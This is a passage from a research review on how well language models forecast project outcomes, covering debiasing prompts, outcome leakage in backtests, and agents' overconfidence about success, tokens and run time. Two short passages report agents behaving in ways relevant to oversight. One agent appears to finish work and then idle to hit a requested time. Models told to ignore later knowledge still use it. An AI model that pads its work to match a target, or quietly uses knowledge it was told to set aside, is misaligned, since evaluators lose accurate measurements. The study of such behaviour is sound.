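In the largest prompt comparison discussed here, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the other prompts changed one thing. Their main analysis accounted for the same questions and models recurring throughout the data, while a simpler one did not. Both corrected for the number of prompts tested.

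| Prompt | Mean forecast | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change in Brier score, simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | – | – |
| Base rate first | 42.8% | −0.011 (p = 0.77) | −0.016 (p = 0.04) |
| Frequency among similar cases | 42.7% | −0.014 (p = 0.77) | −0.019 (p = 0.02) |
| Several reference classes | 44.3% | −0.004 (p = 0.77) | −0.009 (p = 0.23) |
| Premortem | 46.9% | −0.008 (p = 0.77) | −0.013 (p = 0.09) |
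| Warning against overconfidence | 45.8% | 0.000 (p = 1.00) | −0.004 (p = 0.36) |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | +0.030 (p < 0.001) | +0.025 (p = 0.04) |

In the main analysis, no prompt improved accuracy significantly, and two made it significantly worse. One of those was the instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability on the evidence. The outside-view prompts did best, but their gains were significant only in the simpler analysis.

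The gains may also come partly from lower forecasts. The base-rate prompt reduced the mean forecast by 2.5 percentage points. Lowering every forecast by that amount would produce the whole gain of 0.011 only if the control forecasts were about 23 points too high on average. A constant correction fitted on other questions would have been a useful comparison.

A second experiment shows that a prompt can lower forecasts without clearly improving them. Schoenegger and colleagues combined the base-rate and frequency prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. The combined prompt lowered the mean forecast to 38.4%, while the researchers report averages of 41.5% to 44.8% for individual models. Its Brier score was only 0.004 better than the control's, a difference that chance could easily explain.

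These results don't prove that outside-view prompts fail, because the test had little chance of detecting even a fairly large reduction in optimism. As the example with successes and setbacks showed, removing a bias of 10 percentage points improves the Brier score by only 0.01. The standard error for each prompt in the main analysis was about 0.005, so an improvement of that size would rarely remain significant after correction for 37 comparisons. The premortem in the combined prompt was also suited to neutral questions, since it has the model imagine both that the event happened and that it did not. In Klein's premortem, the team imagines only failure.

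*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), by contrast, found that asking for base rates, splitting the problem into parts, adding news and averaging several personas all gave worse Brier scores than a single basic prompt. Both sets of results concern old models. Current forecasting systems already look up historical frequencies as part of their research, so telling them to do so may now change less than it did in 2024. It might change more on a private plan, where there is little to look up.

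None of these studies tests whether models that forecast better also write more realistic plans, so that link remains an assumption. Testing it would require several models scored on the same resolved questions, and a set of plans by each model with recorded outcomes.

### Turning a plan into milestone questions

Evaluators can bring plans closer to the benchmark format by rewriting them as dated yes-or-no questions, much like "Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?" on Manifold. Suppose work on the hairdressers' app starts on 4 January 2027, with three weeks for design, six for programming and three for testing. The evaluator writes one question for each milestone, and the model answers them in a new conversation, with these invented results:

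| Question | Model's probability |
|---|---|
| Will all three founders have approved the final designs by 25 January? | 85% |
| Will a salon have taken a test booking with online payment by 8 March? | 60% |
| Will the app be in the app store, with online payment working, by 29 March? | 35% |
| Will the app have launched by 29 March at a total cost of no more than $40,000? | 25% |
| Will at least 200 customers have paid by 29 June? | 30% |

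The rules must also state how the questions resolve if the company changes its plan. If it never starts, the questions are void. If it starts and later gives up, or launches without online payment, the launch question resolves NO.

The plan's twelve-week schedule ends on 29 March, but the model assigns only a 35% probability to a launch by then. If twelve weeks was meant as a median, that probability should be 50%. The evaluator asks about later dates to find the implied median. If the model gives 48% for 26 April (week 16) and 60% for 24 May (week 20), the median is about 17 weeks. The 30% probability of reaching 200 customers can likewise replace the original plan's 80%, if both use the same deadline.

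Once the questions resolve, the evaluator can score them like forecasts about elections or oil prices. The first result arrives after three weeks. Before then, the format allows a fairer comparison with resolved questions about other people's goals. On Manifold, the crowd's 50% forecasts on such goals came true 39% of the time. If a model's did too, there would be reason to suspect that its 50% forecast for a launch date was also too high.

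The rewriting loses information about how late the work was, though, because a launch on 30 March and a cancelled project both resolve the launch question as NO. Asking about several dates recovers some of this information. Choosing only distant dates would produce easy questions and a misleadingly good Brier score, so the evaluator should fix the dates before seeing the model's answers.

Five questions about one app are not five independent tests, because if the designs are late, every later milestone is probably late too. Suppose nobody can launch without passing the design and test-booking milestones on time. The chance of meeting all three milestones is then the same as the chance of launching, 35%, but multiplying the three probabilities gives 18%. An evaluator who treated the answers as independent would also overstate how much evidence they provide. Comparing debiasing prompts therefore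 requires milestones from many projects, and uncertainty must be calculated by project, not by question.

The questions may leave out the reasoning that made the plan optimistic. If the plan omits the transfer of the salons' existing bookings, no milestone will mention it, and the launch question will reveal the omission only if a working launch requires the transfer. Showing the model the full plan gives it more to judge but may also lead it to take the planner's inside view again, while showing it only the questions puts it in the same position as the strangers on Manifold.

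Finally, the founders control the result. They could meet the milestone by putting an unfinished version in the app store on 29 March, and then spend April repairing it. The question would resolve YES, and the schedule would look realistic.

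## Outcome leakage in tests on past cases

Project records and resolved questions have known outcomes, which the model may have learned. Suppose an evaluator gives a model the 2016 plan for a city's concert hall and asks how likely the hall is to open on time. If the hall opened seven years late and the delay made national news, an answer of 5% may reflect good judgement about building projects or a memory of the headlines. Outcome leakage occurs when information about the outcome reaches the model through its training data, search results or the evaluator's choice of cases. It inflates backtest scores and can make one debiasing prompt look better than another.

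### Three routes to the answer

A model can learn how a project ended from text other than its final report. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that the later events that settle an outcome also shape what people write afterwards, so a model trained on that writing picks up clues about the outcome. For example, an article about the bankruptcy of a project's architect would be enough to suggest how the project ended. The tasks in Anthropic's comparison of Claude with software developers came from open-source projects, so Claude may have seen the hours recorded for some of them in training.

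A model that can search the web may find the answer online, so evaluators usually restrict the search to pages from before the forecast date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this restriction on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They set Google's date filter to the day each question opened, collected about 100 pages per question, and had a language model grade the pages for information from after that day. A third of the pages contained some. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong clue, and for 41% at least one gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, these figures were 81% and 55%.

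Some of these pages had changed since their publication date. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023 because its owners kept updating it. Related stories beside an unchanged 2016 article mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Missing information can also be a clue. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answers whether there would be one by 2024. A firm's current product list that omits a booking app would similarly suggest that the app failed.

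El Lahib and colleagues then took 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page with the answer. The model they used, gpt-oss-120b, had a Brier score of 0.24 when it read only clean pages, the same as without any search. The score improved to 0.11 when it read the pages that held strong clues or the answer. The average effect over all questions would be smaller, since most had no page that gave the answer. Leakage was more common for older questions, with later information in 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 27% for 2025. Backtests of long projects are therefore more exposed to leakage, because they need old forecast dates.

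Search results can leak the outcome even when the pages themselves haven't changed, because today's search engine ranks them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and pages about the city's Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although the institute became famous only with the pandemic. A search for the concert hall's builder as of 2016 might put a minor complaint at the top for the same reason.

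A model can sometimes work out an outcome from the choice of cases, without remembering it or searching for it. One benchmark that Paleka and colleagues examined contains only questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could not have resolved as NO before 2036, so the answer must be YES. At least 3.8% of that benchmark's questions had this flaw, as did at least 10% of another's. Writing questions from old news reports causes a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one set of such questions, even weak classifiers were over 80% accurate.

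An evaluator choosing past plans may pick famous failures, because newspapers and textbooks often cover notorious overruns and rarely mention projects that finished on schedule. A model that recognises this kind of test can predict failure without using anything in the plan. Even if it doesn't, the test will reward pessimism. Suppose 80% of the projects in the test failed, compared with 40% of ordinary projects. A model that gives every project a 60% chance of success has a Brier score of 0.32 on the test, and a prompt that lowers every forecast to 30% improves this to 0.17. On ordinary projects, the same prompt would worsen the score from 0.24 to 0.33.

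Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions that an evaluator could have settled by now, whichever answer turned out to be right. Before looking at how any project went, the evaluator can select every building that the city council approved in 2016 and ask about a date that has already passed.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The easiest way to try to stop a model from using outcomes it remembers is to tell it not to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 and gave them about 470 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 of these had resolved before any of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the rest after all of them. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction would have closed this gap if it had worked, but it removed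 only 48% of it, and every model still did significantly better on the older questions.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, the instruction would work less well for a concert hall project that became a scandal than for an obscure firm's software project.

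An evaluator can't rule out leakage by reading the model's explanation either. When the models reasoned step by step under the instruction, an automated check found no reference to later events in over 98% of the explanations, yet the gap remained. The check flagged models trained for reasoning slightly less often than the others, but their gap was larger (0.097 Brier points against 0.067). Some explanations did refer openly to later events. For example, when asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications it was supposed to ignore.

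### Tracing leaked claims

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, use the explanation more systematically. They split it into single claims and find out when each one became public, mostly by checking the dates of outside sources. They then measure how much each claim contributed to the forecast by rerunning the model with different subsets of the claims.

Suppose the explanation for the concert hall contains two claims. Claim A, that the builder went bankrupt in 2018, is leaked, and claim B, that the design is unusually complex, is not. A alone raises the prediction score by 0.30, B alone raises it by 0.10, and together they raise it by 0.36. A claim's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the claims could be added. A adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.36 − 0.10 = 0.26 if it comes second, so its value is 0.28. B's value is 0.08.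 The leaked claim therefore accounts for 0.28 / 0.36 = 78% of the total increase.

Zhang and colleagues applied this measure to 2,769 questions and three models. The table gives the range across the models.

| What the model had | Leaked weight, questions resolved before the cutoffs | Leaked weight, questions resolved after the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to respect the date | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% |
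| Date-filtered search | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% |
| Date-filtered search and a check of every claim | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% |

The models can't remember the outcomes of questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the leaked claims on those questions must come almost entirely from the search. This agrees with El Lahib and colleagues' audit. In the last row, a supervising step removes claims that are too recent, the model searches again, and the final forecast uses only the claims that remain. On the older questions, this worsened the Brier score by at most 0.015 compared with unchecked search.

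The method covers only the reasons a model writes down, so a model with a clean explanation and an inflated score, like those in Li and colleagues' experiment, would pass. The model that makes the final forecast may also remember the outcome, regardless of which claims it receives.

### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

An evaluator could look for leakage in a model's scores instead of its explanations, by checking whether it does much better on projects that finished before its knowledge cutoff than on those that finished after it. But this standard check can suggest leakage where there is none. Zhang and Stadie tested it on five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised an answer. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later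 half and compared the model's performance with the human crowd's on each. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points, so an evaluator using the check would have wrongly concluded that all four had leakage.

The gaps arise because a model's training data is a better guide to events near its cutoff than to events a year later, so even forecasts made without leaked outcomes become less accurate over time. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to the same period, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017 and none was significant.

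The check can also miss real leakage. Without leakage, a model might forecast older projects worse than recent ones, and remembering the older outcomes might improve its score just enough to make the two equal. Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone put almost no limit on the inflation, the amount by which leakage improves the average score. If a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on old projects, its score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1, so the inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85. Testing more projects doesn't narrow this range.

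Li and colleagues' gap is a comparison of this kind. Even a model that followed their instruction perfectly might do worse on the later questions, because they are further from 1 January 2023. Human forecasters found the two groups about equally hard (0.232 and 0.243), but they had up-to-date news for both.

Two of their other checks are stronger. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended past them, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. Differences in the questions can't explain this gap, although DeepSeek could have benefited from general knowledge of 2024 without remembering any outcomes. Each model's error also jumped at about its own cutoff, by roughly 0.13 and 0.17, which recency alone wouldn't explain if its effect is gradual. There is good evidence that the instruction failed to limit the models to what was known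 in 2023, but it is less certain how much of the remaining gap comes from remembered outcomes.

### How a faint memory removes half the error

Zhang and Stadie model leakage as a pull towards the truth. The leaked forecast is a weighted average of the honest forecast and the outcome (1 or 0, as in the Brier score):

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The weight w is 0 if the model uses no leaked information and 1 if it simply repeats the outcome. The pull shrinks the distance between forecast and outcome by the factor 1 − w, so it shrinks the squared error by (1 − w)². The part of the error that disappears is the inflation:

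inflation = honest error × w(2 − w)

Suppose a model's honest forecast for the concert hall is an 80% chance of success, and the project failed. The squared error of that forecast is 0.8² = 0.64.

| w | Forecast | Squared error | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

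With w = 0.3, the forecast still gives the hall a better than even chance of success, so a reader would not suspect that the outcome had leaked, but the leakage has removed just over half the error. If the forecast without leakage had been 20%, the same w would have lowered the error only from 0.04 to 0.02. Leakage therefore improves scores most where the forecast without it would have been badly wrong and the outcome was widely reported. In a study of optimism, these cases are the well-known failures for which the model would otherwise have overestimated the chance of success.

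To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie created leakage deliberately. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on the same general text, mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. Both copies' documents covered the same recent topics, but only one copy's stated the outcomes. They randomly varied the number of documents per question from 0 to 64. With no documents, the two copies' scores didn't detectably differ. A single document improved the informed copy's Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. At 64 documents, the gain was 13 times as large for the hardest fifth of the questions as for the easiest. The formula predicted most of the gains well but overestimated those on the hardest questions, where the model used less of the information in the documents.

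The experiment also made the informed copy more inclined to answer NO in general, because 83% of the stated outcomes were NO. Its average probability of YES was almost 10 percentage points below the other copy's, even on questions that none of the documents covered. Zhang and Stadie think their concentrated training probably exaggerated this effect. Still, a model trained mostly on documents about failed projects could become more pessimistic about all projects, and an evaluator might mistake this for realism.

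### Two ways to measure the inflation

Measuring leakage requires information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources, each of which needs an assumption.

The first is the date of the model's knowledge cutoff. The model can't remember outcomes from after that date, but its forecasting skill should change gradually across it. If its average Brier score is 0.15 on projects that finished just before the cutoff and 0.21 on those that finished just after, the jump of 0.06 measures the leakage at that point. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity. It assumes that the score would not jump at the cutoff without leakage, and it doesn't measure how much leakage affects projects that finished years earlier.

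The jump can also be too small. There may be little text about the last few weeks before the cutoff because writers and data collectors lag behind events. Some outcomes are also almost certain before they are official, so the model can forecast them well on both sides of the cutoff. This is probably common with projects, since a concert hall that opens seven years late has been visibly late for most of that time.

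The other source is a clean control model, one whose training data ended before any of the projects finished. This method is a difference-in-differences:

inflation = change in the tested model's error − change in the control's error

Suppose the tested model's Brier score is 0.14 on projects that finished before its cutoff and 0.22 on those that finished after it, while the control's scores are 0.21 and 0.24. From the older projects to the newer ones, the tested model's score worsened by 0.08 and the control's by 0.03, so the estimated inflation is 0.05. Adding this to 0.14 gives the tested model a corrected score of 0.19 on the older projects.

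The control can be a worse forecaster overall, as long as its error without leakage changes between the two groups by the same amount as the tested model's would. A weak, old model may not meet this condition because it has too little information about either period for recency to make much difference. The method then counts the tested model's benefit from recency as leakage. Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this with one of their Qwen models. They found no significant inflation with GPT-5 as the matched control, but the estimate rose to 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

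Among leading models, GPT-5.5 showed the one clear sign of leakage. Its score jumped by 0.078 at its documented cutoff in December 2025 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), measured against forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made in real time. Only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff. Five other models had suspicious gaps, but none showed significant leakage when compared with the matched control. However, those tests could reliably detect inflation only above thresholds of 0.046 to 0.098, which is far too coarse for comparing prompts. The best outside-view prompt in the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues improved the Brier score by 0.014, and leakage could create or hide a difference of that size undetected.

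### When a debiasing prompt improves recall

An outside-view prompt about projects similar to a past one may lead the model to recall that project itself, which would raise w in the formula. A premortem carries the same risk, because the model has to explain why the concert hall failed, and journalists have already published the reasons. Both points are inferences from the formula that none of these studies tested.

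Suppose a model's honest forecast is an 80% chance of success for each of ten past projects, six of which succeeded. Suppose also that w is 0.1 with a plain prompt and 0.3 with an outside-view prompt, and that the choice of prompt doesn't change the honest forecasts.

| | Successes | Failures | Mean forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past projects, plain prompt | 82% | 72% | 78% | 0.23 |
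| Past projects, outside-view prompt | 86% | 56% | 74% | 0.14 |
| New projects with the same success rate, either prompt | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.28 |

The outside-view prompt has no effect on a new project, where there is no outcome to recall, although it appears to work as a debiasing method on the past projects. On those, it lowers the mean forecast towards the true rate of 60%, improves the Brier score, and widens the gap between forecasts for successes and failures. It also does better than a constant correction, since subtracting 4 points from every forecast under the plain prompt gives a Brier score of only 0.21.

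Some recall is legitimate. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), which tries to remove leakage from stock forecasts, distinguishes a memory of how a share price moved on a particular date from a lasting belief such as "NVIDIA is a strong company". Removing the belief as well would discard legitimate reasoning. For the concert hall, an outside-view prompt should bring out the knowledge that large cultural buildings usually open late, but a memory that this one opened seven years late is leakage. Both lower the forecast, so the evaluator can't tell from the figure alone which one the model used.

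Some evidence suggests that a prompt can affect past and new cases differently. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning a cutoff, the models' forecasts got worse on the older questions and better on the newer ones. They suggest that reasoning interrupted a shortcut to memorised answers. An evaluator with only the older questions would have rejected a prompt that helped with real forecasting. An outside-view prompt could mislead an evaluator in the opposite way, by improving forecasts on past cases but not on new ones.

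The evaluator can check for this by comparing a prompt's gain on projects that finished before the model's training cutoff with its gain on later ones. A prompt that gains 0.09 on the first group and nothing on the second has probably improved recall of outcomes. The check isn't conclusive, because even without such recall, a prompt might help more in periods that the model's training data covers better. Running both prompts on an older model, whose training ended before any of the projects finished, would help separate the two explanations.

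### Assessing the defences

The safest projects to use finished after the model's knowledge cutoff, as long as the stated cutoff is accurate. Paleka and colleagues describe a case where it may not have been. A version of GPT-4o with a documented cutoff of October 2023 correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023 when its instructions gave its cutoff as November. The model may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a November visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or counting from the model's release date instead. Companies can also add recent facts to a model's standing instructions after training.

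Using only cases whose outcomes came after the model's training cutoff leaves few to test. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) notes that the period after the cutoff is short for popular models, which limits what statistical tests can detect. The shortage is worse for projects, because those that start and finish within a few months are small, and a long project that finishes in that period may have years of reported delays in the training data. A long project is a fair test only if the evaluator also sets the forecast date after the cutoff, when most of the uncertainty may have gone.

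Evaluators can use older cases if they disguise the project, replacing the names of the hall, the city and the builder with neutral labels and shifting the dates. But a model may still recognise a distinctive project from its budget and design, and *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* warns that disguise leaves subtler forms of memory intact. Disguise also removes useful information. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models predict downgrades of companies' credit ratings from texts with and without identifying names and numbers. The models predicted significantly better from the original texts, and the researchers conclude that look-ahead bias, the financial term for leakage, doesn't explain the difference. With plans, hiding the builder's name also hides its record of late projects, which an outside-view prompt should make the model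 consider. A prompt that fails on disguised plans might therefore still work on undisguised ones.

Researchers can also train models only on text from before a chosen date. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) lists several such models, including Time Machine GPT and ChronoGPT, and describes a comparison in which date-limited models' predictions of next-day share returns were about as profitable as those of a much larger ordinary model. The researchers who ran it concluded that leakage was modest there. But training such models is expensive, and a prompt that helps a small model trained on old text may not help a current one. Zhang and Stadie add that a model trained before any of the test cases' outcomes were known would be too outdated to represent the model being tested.

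For search, El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen collections of web pages saved before the outcome, though they didn't test how well these work. FutureSearch has built a benchmark that returns only saved pages but still uses today's Google to rank them, so later events may influence which pages the model reads first. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a simple word-matching search or an older ranking model instead, though these give worse results. These search methods don't affect what the model remembers from training.

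Unpublished records may be the best source of older cases. A software firm's internal log of estimates and results, if it never appeared online, can't have entered the training data directly. It also helps if the cases are obscure. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* describes models' recall as strong for well-known shares and close to chance for obscure or recently listed companies. An evaluator could run the plain and outside-view prompts on every project in the firm's log, without web access, and check whether the outside-view prompt improves on the plain one as much as it does for famous projects. The evaluator would also have to keep the log away from any service that trains on its users' data, because the next model might otherwise be trained on the results.

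## Short tasks that agents can carry out

An evaluator can ask a model for an estimate, have an AI agent built on the same model attempt the task immediately, and record the result within minutes or hours. This avoids the leakage that affects old cases, because the model can't remember an outcome that doesn't exist yet. The evaluator can also repeat the attempt, which companies don't do with product launches. If an agent completes a task in 8 of 32 attempts, an 80% forecast for that task was clearly too high.

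Some leakage is still possible, because many of these tasks come from public benchmarks whose solutions may be in the training data. An agent that can reproduce published solutions will succeed more often than on new tasks, so its forecasts may look less optimistic than they are. If a model identifies the benchmark, its forecasts may also draw on the share of tasks that earlier models solved.

### Separate sessions for the estimate and the work

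A careful test has five steps:

1. Choose tasks with an automatic test of success, and remove any time limit.
2. Give the model each task in a new session and ask for its chance of success, its running time and the number of tokens it will use, but not for a solution. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token.
3. Start another session that doesn't contain the estimate, and let the agent work until it stops.
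4. Time and test the work from outside the agent's workspace, so that the agent can't change the record.
5. Repeat the attempt several times.

Repeated runs matter because a model's token use can vary widely on the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software tasks. On average, a model's highest token count on a task was about twice its lowest, and in extreme cases it was 30 times as high. No single estimate could have matched all four runs, so comparing the estimate with their median is fairer.

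The agent needs to make its estimate in a separate session from the task, because the estimate could otherwise affect the work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time. In 14 of 158 runs with usable transcripts, it appeared to finish the task and then slept. An agent that has just forecast 30 minutes might also treat that figure as a requested time, which would make the forecast look accurate. A deadline similarly affected when Buehler's students finished. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 would be less likely to work to its own forecast, since it met the requested time in only 4% of runs.

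A model that reasons before it answers may solve a short task in its hidden reasoning before estimating its chance of success. Barkan and colleagues switched this reasoning off for their single-step tasks so that the estimates came first. When an agent predicts its total token use, making the estimate also adds to that total. Lin and colleagues avoided this by recording each run first, then asking for estimates based on copies of the record cut off at different points.

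### Overconfidence about success

Barkan and colleagues first tested models on 1,140 short Python tasks. They warned the models in the prompt that failing after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake", yet every model overestimated its success rate. The error shrank steadily from the least capable of Anthropic's Claude models to the most capable, but Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models showed no such trend.

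In the second experiment, models could learn from their own results. Each model received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. It could decline a contract, or accept it and earn a dollar if it succeeded or lose a dollar if it failed. Half of the tasks came from a set that every model had solved and half from a set that every model had failed, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. The prompt told the models to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence, so they had both a warning and a small reference class of their own attempts.

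After eight contracts, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and by the fifth contract was accepting only about half of the work, which raised its profits. But its AUROC, which measures how well estimates separate successes from failures, did not improve, so the effect was much like lowering every estimate by the same amount.

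In a third experiment, ten models repaired real software and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after every command they ran. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and GPT-4o was the only model that became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first command. This fits the finding by Kaddour and colleagues that reviews of finished patches were weak.

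Newer models make the same error. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested three models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a server. One of them, GLM-5.2, is a leading model with openly available weights, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, and the researchers ran 32 attempts at every task. The tasks came from two benchmarks, the harder of which is Terminal-Bench 2.1.

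| Model | TBLite: success rate, overconfidence | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate, overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73%, +13 points | 62%, +15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55%, +22 points | 32%, +24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42%, +38 points | 22%, +41 points |

All three models gave lower estimates on the harder benchmark, but their success rates fell slightly more, so their overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 points. The same estimate could be nearly right for one model and far too high for another. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

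The estimates also scored worse than giving the same forecast for every task. On TBLite, the models' Brier scores were 0.21, 0.30 and 0.40. A forecaster who knew each model's overall success rate and gave it for every task would have scored no worse than 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24, respectively.

### Recognising hard tasks and failing attempts

A high AUROC can come entirely from recognising which tasks are hard. Suppose an agent completes an easy task in five of six attempts and a hard one in one of six. It gives every attempt at the easy task an 80% chance of success and every attempt at the hard task 20%. Its AUROC over all twelve attempts is 0.83, although its estimates don't distinguish between successful and failed attempts at the same task.

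Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, measured separately how well an agent could predict which tasks it would fail and which attempts at the same task would fail. The agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. It stated its confidence at every step, and training rewarded confidence that was close to the eventual outcome. In the first three steps, AUROC over all tasks rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. Among attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant gain. The agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts. In a second game, TextWorld, it did become better at predicting which attempts would fail in the first few steps, although that gain disappeared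 over the whole game.

The number of steps taken is another misleading clue. An agent still working after many steps is often in trouble, so a long run suggests failure whatever confidence the agent states. In recorded runs from three environments, a predictor that used only the step number and output length had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, compared with 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 for the trained agent's stated confidence. The step count can't affect an estimate made before the work begins, but it matters if an evaluator asks for new estimates during a project.

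Training also reduced the agent's calibration error in ALFWorld from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning how rarely it succeeded. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that kept these low estimates would be far too pessimistic about tasks that usually succeed.

Evaluators should calculate AUROC among tasks of similar type and length, as well as across the whole test. If a test mixes exam questions with eight-hour programming jobs, a debiasing prompt may raise AUROC merely by making the model better at separating the questions from the jobs, which won't help a founder choose between two versions of the same app.

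### Underestimating tokens and other resources

Agents also tend to underestimate the resources they will use. In the study by Bai and colleagues, models predicted their own token use before starting a task, after a chance to explore the code. All of them underestimated it, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. They were better at predicting how much they would write than how much they would read. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the amount the model reads grows quickly and makes up most of the cost.

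Lin and colleagues studied estimates that models made while working. At each point in a recorded run, they asked the model for an estimated range for what it still needed, or a statement that the task had become impossible. They tested five models in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required several searches, software repairs, and a simulated warehouse. In the warehouse, the agent manages stock over 24 weeks and has to predict money, time and storage space.

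In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it. The ranges they gave contained the true figure at most half the time. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted that success was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at these estimates. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, but in one place they apply it to the accuracy of the ranges and in another to predictions of whether the task is still possible. The correlation can use only 15 combinations because the warehouse has no success rate, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.7. Individual cases show more clearly that a model can be good at the tasks but poor at the estimates. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most search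 questions correctly (75.8%), but its ranges contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The warehouse test also included a simple control, which assumed that every remaining week would use as much storage space or money as the average week so far. The models' predictions were usually better than the control's for storage space, but often not for money. An evaluator could use the same control to test a debiasing prompt that asks a model to revise a budget halfway through a project.

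### Overestimating run time

Errors in run time estimates usually go the other way. Garikaparthi tested four models, and the reported estimates that were four to seven times too long came from the two leading ones. On 68 tasks that took between 1 and 90 seconds, the median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, underestimated the time, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual figure. On six longer tasks that required tools, the estimates were off by a factor of five to ten.

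The leading models also seemed to judge time by apparent difficulty. Garikaparthi chose 11 pairs in which the harder-looking task finished first, and asked which task would take longer. GPT-5 answered correctly for only two pairs.

AgentTime tested newer agents on longer work, using 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. The tasks included exam questions, document editing, programming and AI research. Each agent forecast its run time for a task in one session and did the task in another, without a time limit.

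| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median run time | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Share of forecasts that were too long | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Average ratio of forecast to run time | 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical error in either direction | factor of 3.8 | factor of 2.9 | factor of 2.6 |
| Compression exponent | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

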